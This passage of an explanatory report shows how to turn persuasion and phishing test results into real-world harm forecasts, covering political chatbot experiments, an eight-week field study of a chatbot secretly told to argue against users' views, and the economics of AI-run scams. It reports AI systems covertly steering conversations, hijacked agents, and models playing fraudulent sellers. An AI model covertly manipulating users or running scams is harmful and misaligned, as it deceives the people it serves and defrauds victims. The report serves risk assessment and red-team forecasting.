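The unequal discounts also distort the comparison of scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, fewer than the 57,000 from the national chatbot campaign. Yet they conclude that adverts are much easier to scale. At the median expert's 14%, the YouTube adverts would win about 294,000 votes, which fits that conclusion much better.

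### More persuasive models

Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the chatbots now persuaded people more than campaign adverts did. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the advert by 13.5.

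This was the only direct comparison with an advert. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advert with a blank page, so the researchers took the advert's effect from the 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants. That gave an estimated effect of 5.9 points for the advert, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment tested only chatbots, and neither experiment checked whether the effects lasted.

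The results are weaker evidence of progress in AI than they appear. On college fees, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also raised support by 20.3 points in 2025, and the gap opened because the advert's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots improved by about one point. The participants and the chatbots' instructions differed between the studies, so these comparisons can't establish how much the models themselves improved.

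Even so, a conversation may now persuade more people than an advert does. A chatbot that is 1.5 times as persuasive, as in the comparison on college fees, would cost a third less per vote, or $32 to $49 instead of $48 to $74. With equal discounts, adverts would still be at least 30 times cheaper, because better arguments don't help with people who never open the chat. The participants in the new experiments all came from Prolific, so the results provide no new evidence about how many people would open the chat.

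Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the number of people who see digital content generally matters more than how persuasive it is. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

The chatbot studies fit this pattern. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, 1.7 times the average. In Chen and colleagues' Meta trials, the share of viewers who typed at least one message more than tripled, from 0.38% without payment to 1.24% with a $1 gift card. The trials used different adverts and ran a month apart, so the gift card may not explain all of the increase. Even so, a forecaster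 would learn more from another recruitment trial than from a slightly better measurement of how persuasive the chatbot is.

### What could widen reach

Most of the cost in the Meta trials came from finding people to talk to. That cost disappears if people already use the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders. Without recruitment, a conversation would cost only the five cents or so needed to run the model, the same as one showing of an advert at the price Chen and colleagues used. If the effects of both were discounted equally, chatbots would then cost no more than adverts, and they would cost less if their effects survived better.

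A campaign can't simply buy this kind of access, because the company that runs the chatbot would have to cooperate or someone would have to gain control of the system without its consent. A forecast for an ordinary political campaign should therefore include the cost of recruiting people, while a forecast for a dishonest AI company or a successful hacker can leave it out. In either case, forecasters shouldn't assume that the survey effect carries over unchanged, since the eight-week field experiment found little effect when a chatbot inserted political arguments into everyday use.

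AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could widen reach in a similar way. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that people increasingly rely on agents, including those built by third parties, for political information and election advice. Anyone who took control of a popular agent could quickly reach its users and choose which groups to target. The researchers describe this as a risk but did not test it. To estimate such an attack's reach, a forecaster would need to know how many people use the agent, how many of them ask about politics, and how long the attacker could keep control.

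Ordinary campaigns can reach people by text message. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and volunteers already use texting services to hold two-way conversations with voters. Some campaigns reportedly use AI for these conversations, and in India and Brazil much campaigning takes place on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Texts reach people who would never click on an advert for a chatbot, and recipients can start a conversation by replying. The figure to look for is the share of recipients who reply more than once, because most people who opened Chen and colleagues' paid chat never typed anything.

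Campaigns can also put AI-written content directly into social media feeds, without a conversation. This usually persuades fewer of the people who see it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Reading therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

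Reaching more people could make up for that loss. If reading an argument persuades someone about two-thirds as much as a conversation does, the 55 conversations from the unpaid Meta trial had the same total effect as about 84 careful readers. The trial's adverts reached 14,523 accounts. A campaign that put its argument in the advert would have had a larger total effect if 0.6% of those people had read it as carefully as a survey participant.

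People can also write persuasive content without AI. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which messages from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved opinions by about two to four points out of 100, roughly as much as messages written by ordinary people. If a campaign already has writers, AI text of that quality would add harm mainly by letting it post more. But more posts don't guarantee more readers, because people have limited time and rival campaigns can fill the same feeds.

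## Adjust a persuasion effect for ordinary use

A company that uses its own chatbot to influence people's politics doesn't have to pay to recruit users. But most people open a chatbot to plan a trip or write an email, and a company that wants to stay undetected has to wait for a suitable moment to bring up politics. Survey experiments avoid this wait by assigning people a political conversation. Velez and colleagues measured how persuasive a chatbot still is when it has to wait.

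### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, which ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and a phone app. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, with paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people who were still active into three groups:

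- The stealth group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the person was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or automation.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot.
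- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks ran from August to late September 2026, and the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, talked with a chatbot inside the survey, and answered the questions again. Everyone outside the overt group talked with the chatbot about autumn.

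| Movement towards the chatbot's side (95% interval) | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The yes-or-no item treats a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a ballot question in which supporters vote yes and everyone else votes no.

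The overt effect is about ten times the stealth effect in the first row and 21 times in the second, but the stealth estimate of 1 point is too imprecise for the second ratio to be informative. If the yes-or-no effect had shrunk by the same factor as the attitude effect, it would have been 2 points, well inside the interval for the stealth estimate. The tenfold ratio is also rough, because the interval for that stealth effect runs from zero to about a fifth of the overt effect. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect.

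### Everyone assigned, or only those who heard the argument

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they received it. Here it includes people whose stealth chatbot never brought up basic income. That makes it the right measure of what a company would gain by changing its chatbot's instructions, but we can't tell from it why the gain is so small.

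For that, Velez and colleagues also estimated a complier effect. A complier is someone who receives the treatment if assigned to it and doesn't otherwise, in this case someone who would hear the chatbot argue its assigned side only as a member of the stealth group. The calculation divides the average effect by the extra share of people reached:

> complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (share reached if assigned − share reached if not assigned)

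Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If roughly half the group heard nothing and so didn't change their views, the other half must have changed theirs by about twice the group average. The complier effect, meaning the effect on people who heard the argument because they were assigned to the group, is 0.068 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136.

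This method assumes that assignment makes nobody less likely to hear the argument, which is hard to doubt here. It also assumes that assignment changes views only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. That may not be quite true, because the chatbot hedged in some conversations that mentioned basic income. If those conversations also changed minds, 0.068 is a little too high.

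The complier effect splits the tenfold gap in two:

> 0.36 ÷ 0.034 = (0.068 ÷ 0.034) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3 ≈ 10.6

In the harm chain, the factor of 2 is part of reach and the factor of 5.3 is part of the conditional effect. A forecaster who estimates reach separately should therefore keep about 19% of the overt effect (0.068 ÷ 0.36). Keeping only 9% (0.034 ÷ 0.36) and then multiplying by reach would discount twice for the people who never heard the argument.

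### Too few openings

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching as many people without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

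The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversation. About 1.8% of conversations on the platform concerned economic problems, and 4.5% concerned everyday money and work. Immigration accounted for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%, so a chatbot instructed to change views on abortion would have had far fewer chances to try. Even when the subject was basic income, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

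Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The experiment supports this only in part, because limited reach explains only the smaller of the two factors. The larger factor applies to people who did hear the argument, though they may have paid it little attention.

### Brief mentions and fading effects

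The models themselves could persuade people. In an earlier test on Prolific, one conversation about basic income shifted participants' views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

On the platform, however, the chatbot was answering a question about something else. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A side experiment during the four introductory weeks tested hidden instructions about a conversation's main subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. That is about half the effect of the overt conversation on basic income, though the topics and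 comparison groups differ.

The side experiment's effect also faded, falling to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the main experiment, the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the complier effect was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. If fading explains all of that difference, the factor of 5.3 splits further into about 2 for fading and 2.6 for a weaker message. This is only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

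The overt effect would have faded as well. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. If the overt effect kept about 40% of its size after a month, as the effect of GPT-4o conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14. That would be roughly four times the stealth effect rather than ten. Four times is the better guess for a vote held a month after the overt conversation, with the stealth chatbot still running.

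Velez and colleagues also checked whether people with more exposure were persuaded more. They replayed each person's conversations from the introductory weeks to predict how often the stealth chatbot would have a chance to persuade them, and divided people into thirds by that prediction. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations per person and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third was no more persuaded.

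That result is weaker than it sounds. If each conversation added the same amount, the top third would have moved by about 0.05 standard deviations and the bottom third by about 0.02. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect a difference that small. It also didn't test heavy exposure, since even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The finding counts against a steep rise with each extra mention, but twenty mentions might still have a larger effect than two.

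### Which way the study could be wrong

Several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in normal use. The researchers paid people to keep talking and added prompts that steered them towards economics. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect opinions to shift less on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

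Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The instructions were restrained, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs that pushed basic income too awkwardly. The researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources, which a determined company might do. They warned participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more wary. Participants had used this chatbot for only a month, while some people have relied on theirs for years.

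A longer campaign would mainly increase reach. Just before the researchers added the new features, another 32 or so people were encountering basic income each week. At that pace, the chatbot would have needed at least 30 more weeks to reach everyone in the stealth group, and probably longer, because people who never discuss money or work would take the longest to reach. Reaching everyone would only about double the effect, unless repetition also makes each argument stronger.

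A company could instead have its chatbot promote a view even where it is irrelevant. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A chatbot that does this can raise the topic in any conversation, but it makes the steering obvious. Even in the experiment, users found the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less keen to keep using it.

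The experiment therefore applies when a company, or someone who has hijacked its system, secretly steers everyday conversations through a chatbot's instructions, but not when persuaders have no need to hide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A fundraiser can ask for money openly, and so can a fraudster posing as one. For either, a forecaster should start from the effect of an openly persuasive conversation and separately estimate how many people would have one.

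### When users bring up politics themselves

A chatbot doesn't have to bring up an election if the user asks about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to stop a Republican from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat. If someone had secretly biased the model, she would have received the biased advice while she was deciding.

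How common such conversations are depends on the definition and the date. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* counts conversations that are mainly about politics or public records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses a much broader category: any conversation that touches on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic's later post, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), adds figures for Election Day.

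| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics or public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics | about 10% |
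| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

The share of conversations about elections rose roughly tenfold in about six weeks, so a forecast for Election Day based on the September figure would be far too low. Primaries have a smaller effect. Free Systems found that they raised the share of political conversations by about 20% in states that voted in May. Only 3% of the political conversations in its data ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Those voters have probably heard little from anyone else, so a biased answer could influence them more than it would in a presidential race.

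These are shares of conversations, but forecasting requires shares of people. If someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance that at least one is about an election is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about a third. The true share of users who have such a conversation is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely will account for many of them. Velez and colleagues point out that these people also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

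### Why there is no standard discount

Political scientists found large gaps between studies and practice long before chatbots. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments, which test campaigning on real voters during elections. On average, campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

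An average effect of zero can include campaigns that work, so it doesn't justify multiplying every persuasion effect by zero. Kalla and Broockman also describe how Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to find out who could be persuaded. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

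Where a ratio can be calculated, its size depends on the starting point:

| Study result | Result in practice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overt chat with the same voters, 0.36 | Stealth chatbot, 0.034 | 11 |
| Chat with DeepSeek on Prolific, 0.56 | Stealth chatbot, 0.034 | 16 |
| Chat with Claude on Prolific, 0.82 | Stealth chatbot, 0.034 | 24 |
| Published nudges, 8.7 points | Nudge units, 1.4 points | 6 |
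| Published nudges, 33.4% increase | Nudge units, 8.0% increase | 4 |

The first three rows have the same field outcome and differ only in the demonstration. A red team that had run only the Prolific test with Claude would have needed to divide its result by 24 to match the field outcome. The last two rows describe the same nudge trials, because DellaVigna and Linos report the effects both in percentage points and relative to how many people would have acted anyway. The gap is smaller on the second measure.

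The gaps also have different causes. Selective publication is the main cause of the nudge gap, but it can't explain the gap in the chatbot experiment, where the same researchers planned both measurements in advance and reported both. A forecaster can apply a ratio from one case to another only if the same features of the study are absent in practice in both. Dividing the effect of an overt conversation by ten is a reasonable start for a chatbot that covertly slips in political remarks. The factor of 5.3, which applies to brief, half-forgotten mentions, would be wrong for a campaign's own chatbot that argues openly with people who chose to talk to it.

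### What one percentage point can do

A small effect can still change who wins. Say a referendum has 10 million voters, 3 million of whom use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the side that the chatbot's company secretly favours. That leaves 1.5 million people to persuade. The stealth effect of 1 point already accounts for users who never hear the argument, so it applies to all 1.5 million and would switch 15,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

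Whether that matters depends on how close the race is. Suppose the polls show a tie, and the final margin typically differs from the polls by about 4 points (one standard deviation of a bell curve):

| Effect on targeted users | Votes switched | Change in margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth, lower limit (−1.6 points) | −24,000 | −0.5 points | 45% |
| Stealth, best estimate (1 point) | 15,000 | 0.3 points | 53% |
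| Stealth, upper limit (3.7 points) | 55,500 | 1.1 points | 61% |
| Overt conversation with every target (21 points) | 315,000 | 6.3 points | 94% |

Someone who applied the survey result to every targeted user would conclude that the company could nearly determine the winner. Based on the field result, the company would have a slight advantage, or possibly none. If the favoured side were 8 points behind, its chance of winning would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7% under the best estimate. These figures all use an effect measured on basic income, so they are probably too high for a referendum on which most people have made up their minds.

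An effect of this size would be very hard to see from the outside. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success in studies hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world, and points to the lack of evidence that it has. That lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt shifts of 20 points, which pollsters would notice, but a poor reason to doubt a shift of 1 point. Velez and colleagues couldn't detect a shift that small in any of their weekly surveys, even with a control group and more than 2,300 people answering each time.

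## Follow a fraud attempt from click to lost money

Unlike a persuasion campaign, which succeeds when someone changes their mind, fraud succeeds only when money leaves the victim's account and is not recovered. A fraudulent email has to pass several stages before that happens, and most phishing tests stop at the click.

Suppose criminals target 10,000 people with an email as enticing as the AI emails in the smaller phishing trial, where 54% of recipients clicked. The rates below are invented, but the opening and click rates multiply to 54% to match the trial.

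| Stage | Share who pass it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the inbox | 50% | 5,000 |
| The person opens it | 60% | 3,000 |
| The person clicks the link | 90% | 2,700 |
| The person enters usable details or starts a conversation | 15% | 405 |
| Money leaves the account | 20% | 81 |
| The bank fails to stop or recover it | 50% | about 40 |

Half of the 10,000 targets received the email. Of those, 54% clicked, or about 2,700 people, but only 40 people, or 0.4% of all targets, lost money. Multiplying the click rate by all 10,000 targets would give 5,400, which overstates both the clicks and the victims. Multiplying it by a whole country's population makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

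The later rates also depend on who clicked. If a fraudster rewrites the email so that more people click out of curiosity, a smaller share of those who click may type in a password. The fraudster could even steal less money with an email that has twice the click rate.

For the last stage, the forecaster has to decide whose losses count. If a bank refunds a customer from its own funds, the fraudster keeps the money but the customer loses nothing. The stolen money counts as a loss in a forecast of total harm, but not in a forecast of harm to customers.

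### What 350 million spam emails earned

In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its emails to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, and recorded what visitors did there. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another offered an electronic postcard, which in the spammers' version was a program that added the visitor's computer to the network.

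| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers | 24% | 25% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Reached the purchase page, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |
| Share of visits that led to this step | 0.27% | 8.3% |

The pharmacy campaign got one customer for every 12.4 million emails. Per email sent, the postcard campaign drew 1.5 times as many visits as the pharmacy campaign, but 47 times as many people took the final step. A test that measured only clicks would have made the two campaigns look almost equally effective.

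The 28 orders would have brought in about $2,700. At the prices reported at the time, paying someone else to send that many emails would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, using computers they already controlled.

These rates are old, and the researchers warned against applying them to other campaigns. The pharmacy's customers also wanted what they were ordering, unlike victims of fraud. Filters also treat mass spam differently from individually written emails. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 0.007% of the pharmacy emails into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. The university filter that Czybik and colleagues tested stopped almost none of their phishing emails. A delivery rate from Storm would therefore be far too low for emails written individually by AI.

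### A profit estimate built on a guess

To estimate how profitable AI phishing could be, the smaller trial's researchers needed to know what share of clicks lead to money. They found no credible figure, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which ranged from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. They assumed that each success earned $136 and that each email took a minute of someone's time, paid at average Russian wages.

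| Assumed share of clicks that earn money | Profit per hour | People to target before the tool pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (lowest industry) | $18 | 54,123 |
| 2.35% (median) | $95 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% (highest industry) | $339 | 2,859 |

The emails and the 54% click rate are the same in every row. At the Storm pharmacy's 0.27% conversion rate, the fraudster would have to target about 300,000 people to recover the cost of building the tool. With the median conversion rate but the larger study's 10% click rate, the number would be about 90,000. The researchers also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they think their profit estimates are probably too high.

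*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) reports that 60% of participants "fell victim" to AI-automated phishing, but its detailed results are click rates. It also reports that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. The process it describes runs from collecting targets to improving the emails, and doesn't include talking to the people who respond or getting money out of them, which is most of the work in many frauds.

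### Why a scammer might tell a ridiculous story

Whether that work is worthwhile depends on a base rate, which here is the share of people who would pay if a fraudster pursued them. Pursuing everyone is profitable if:

> share who will pay × money taken from each payer > cost per target

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, writes the condition as d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who will pay, C is the cost of pursuing one person, and G is the net profit from each person who pays. The money taken from each payer is G + C, so the two versions are equivalent. If 1% of people would pay, the net profit from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of pursuing one person.

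Herley used this to explain why so many scam emails promise money from Nigeria, although many people associate the country with exactly this scam. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of the money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to spend time on everyone who answers, and that time is wasted on people who later back out. Herley argues that a ridiculous story helps the scammer by putting off nearly everyone except the most gullible.

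An example with invented numbers shows how this works, and what changes when an AI system takes over the conversations:

| | Ridiculous story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer | 50 | 1,000 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 6 | 10 |
| Money taken | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $30 | $10,500 | −$10,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 30 cents | $11,985 | $19,700 |

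If each conversation costs $30, the scammer breaks even when 1.5% of the people who answer send money. The ridiculous story is profitable because 12% of the people who answer it send money, but the plausible story loses money because only 1% do. If each conversation costs 30 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.015%, and the plausible story becomes the more profitable one.

The number of victims then rises from six to ten, even though the AI is no more persuasive than the person it replaced. A red team that compared the two on the same targets would find no difference and might conclude that AI added no harm. Data from real conversations could be just as misleading, because the share of conversations ending in payment would fall from 12% to 1% while the total loss grew.

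*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates. Most of the ridiculous emails might come from beginners who rarely make money, while a small number of more plausible emails do better. That would undermine his explanation of the Nigerian story, but the break-even condition would still hold.

There is also direct evidence that scammers screen their targets. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, mostly low-level workers who had been trafficked into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Workers in these scams build an online relationship with a victim over weeks or months, and their bosses then steer the victim to a fake investment platform. One survivor described having to find out each person's job, city, family background and investment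 experience in the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts.

### Victims who were not worth pursuing

A scammer who can't afford to pursue everyone can rank people by how likely they seem to pay and pursue only those at the top. Herley calculates how far down the list the scammer should go to make the most profit. Suppose one person in 10,000 would pay, and the ranking puts a random payer above a random non-payer 95% of the time. If the profit from a payer is 20 times the cost of a failed attempt, the most profitable plan reaches only 6.5% of the people who would pay. Pursuing the rest would cost more in failed attempts than it would earn.

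In this model, the best cut-off depends on (1 − d)/d × C/G. Cutting the cost by a factor of ten therefore has almost exactly the same effect on the cut-off as making payers ten times as common. Herley gives results for populations with more payers, which can be used to work out what cheaper attempts would do in a population of 200 million:

| Profit from a payer ÷ cost of a failed attempt | Share of would-be payers pursued | Victims |
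|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 1,300 |
| 200 | 30% | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 68% | 13,700 |

When the cost falls a hundredfold, the number of victims rises more than tenfold, even though the scammer is no better at persuading people or ranking them. A test on volunteers can't show this because the testers have already decided whom to contact.

Herley expected real attackers to be more cautious than his formula implies, because they could run out of money before their first success. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail. Those failures would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt but only $5 at half a cent per attempt, so cheap conversations also remove much of the reason for caution.

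AI may also improve the ranking. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models scammers who put more effort into a conversation only as they become convinced the other person is a real victim worth pursuing. It considers what happens when scammers use AI for this screening while defenders send AI decoys to gather intelligence about the scams. In Herley's terms, decoys also lower the share of payers among the targets who seem promising.

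### What a scam conversation costs

Half a cent is a realistic price for a short conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a common marketplace scam in which a seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with a second copy of the same model as the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

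That 61% doesn't forecast human losses any more than a click rate does, because the buyers were AI models instructed to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions. Three of the four types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, but the most guarded type paid in only 21%, so a different mix of buyers would change the overall rate. The rate also depends on which model is the seller. Grok refused every time, while Kimi, the model a criminal would use, got paid in 99 of its 120 conversations.

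The costs are more useful for a forecast. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, and the four cheapest sellers cost less than half a cent per payment. The fee was $70, or $35 up front with the rest on delivery. At half a cent per conversation and $35 per payer, the scam breaks even if one person in 7,000 pays.

If a person handled the chats instead, spending ten minutes on each at the Russian wage from the phishing estimate, each conversation would cost 91 cents, and one person in 38 would have to pay to cover that cost. The AI seller could therefore profit from a population in which payers are about 180 times as rare.

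Real buyers might take longer to convince than the simulated ones, who usually paid by the third turn. If their conversations cost 20 times as much, the AI seller would need one payer in 350, still a far lower rate than the human seller needs.

### Where AI saves less

Long romance scams may have the most labor for AI to replace. In one compound division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff did the outreach and chatting. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages, but none described an AI system running the whole relationship. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each use of a model.

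This fits Squire's low costs, because a romance scam involves far more messages and each worker handles dozens of chats at once. As an invented example, suppose a compound spends $600 a month on a worker who runs 30 chats, or $20 per chat. An AI agent that sent 50 messages a day at one cent each would cost $15 per chat each month. Switching to AI would save only a quarter, which would add few new targets. Gressel and colleagues expect the balance to shift as model prices fall and police raids make compounds harder to run.

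They also tested whether an AI could build the necessary trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, a person and an AI system posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. With so few volunteers, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners. The human partners had only six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps.

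It is much easier to agree to install a free app than to send someone your savings. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while many real targets never answer the first message. The 46% is therefore an estimate for one late stage of the scam, among people who reach it.

Better figures are hard to find. *Victim as a Service* (2025) notes that few complete transcripts of long trust-building scams exist and presents a system that poses as victims to collect more. The transcripts it collects can show what scammers ask for and when, but not how many real people would pay, because the victims are simulated.

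### Getting the money out

AI does less to make the final stage cheaper. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds hand victims to senior specialists to take the money, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Squire's test left out the marketplace listing, the seller's account and the movement of money. Herley counts a stolen banking password as a failure unless the attacker can use it to make an irreversible transfer.

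The seller bears the cost of moving money only when a target pays, so it reduces the gain from each payer without raising the cost per target. If it cost $10 to move each $35 delivery fee, the AI seller would need one payer in 5,000 targets to break even instead of one in 7,000, which would hardly discourage anyone.

A shortage of accounts to receive the money could matter much more. Suppose payment companies close each account after 20 fraudulent payments and a gang can open 50 accounts a month. The gang can collect at most 1,000 fees a month, or $35,000, however many conversations its AI holds. If it was already collecting that much with human sellers, switching to AI would increase its profit without increasing its victims' losses.

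## Account for differences between the people tested and the people exposed

Whether a scam breaks even depends on how many people in a population would pay, and testers can get that number badly wrong by studying the wrong people. An average effect measured in a test applies to another population only if both have the same mix of whatever makes the effect larger or smaller. Other differences don't matter. For example, if left-handed people click on scam emails as often as everyone else, a panel full of left-handers would not distort the measured click rate.

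### Reweighting a test

When the mix differs, a forecaster can measure the effect in each group separately and recombine the results:

> effect in the target population = sum over all groups of (group's share of the target population × effect in that group)

Suppose testers send a phishing email to 80 people under 60 and 20 people over 60. If 5% of the younger people and 15% of the older people click, the overall click rate is 7%. If 60% of the target population is over 60, the predicted click rate there is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%.

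The forecaster can get the same answer by weighting each participant by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the test. Each older participant then counts as three people and each younger one as half a person. This reduces precision to roughly that of a test of 50 people, because 20 people now account for 60% of the total weight.

In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) lists three assumptions behind this kind of adjustment. First, the comparison within the test has to be sound, which random assignment ensures. Second, every important group in the target population has to appear in the test, because weighting can't make up for a missing group. Third, the over-60s in the test have to respond as other over-60s would, which the testers can't check from their own data.

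The forecaster also has to choose which groups to reweight by. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) covers about 14,700 employees who received simulated phishing emails at work. The youngest and oldest employees were more likely to fall for them, as were people who used computers often but only for specialised tasks. Gender combined with type of computer use made a difference to clicks, but gender alone made no detectable difference, so reweighting the results by gender alone would have left the estimated click rate almost unchanged.

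Some differences between people don't follow categories such as age or job. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) found that a cue that puts one person off an email can draw another in. Two people of the same age and job may therefore react in opposite ways, and small tests can't establish who will react which way. Heiding and colleagues later tested 101 volunteers and left the question of which people click on which emails to larger studies.

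### One advert, two estimates

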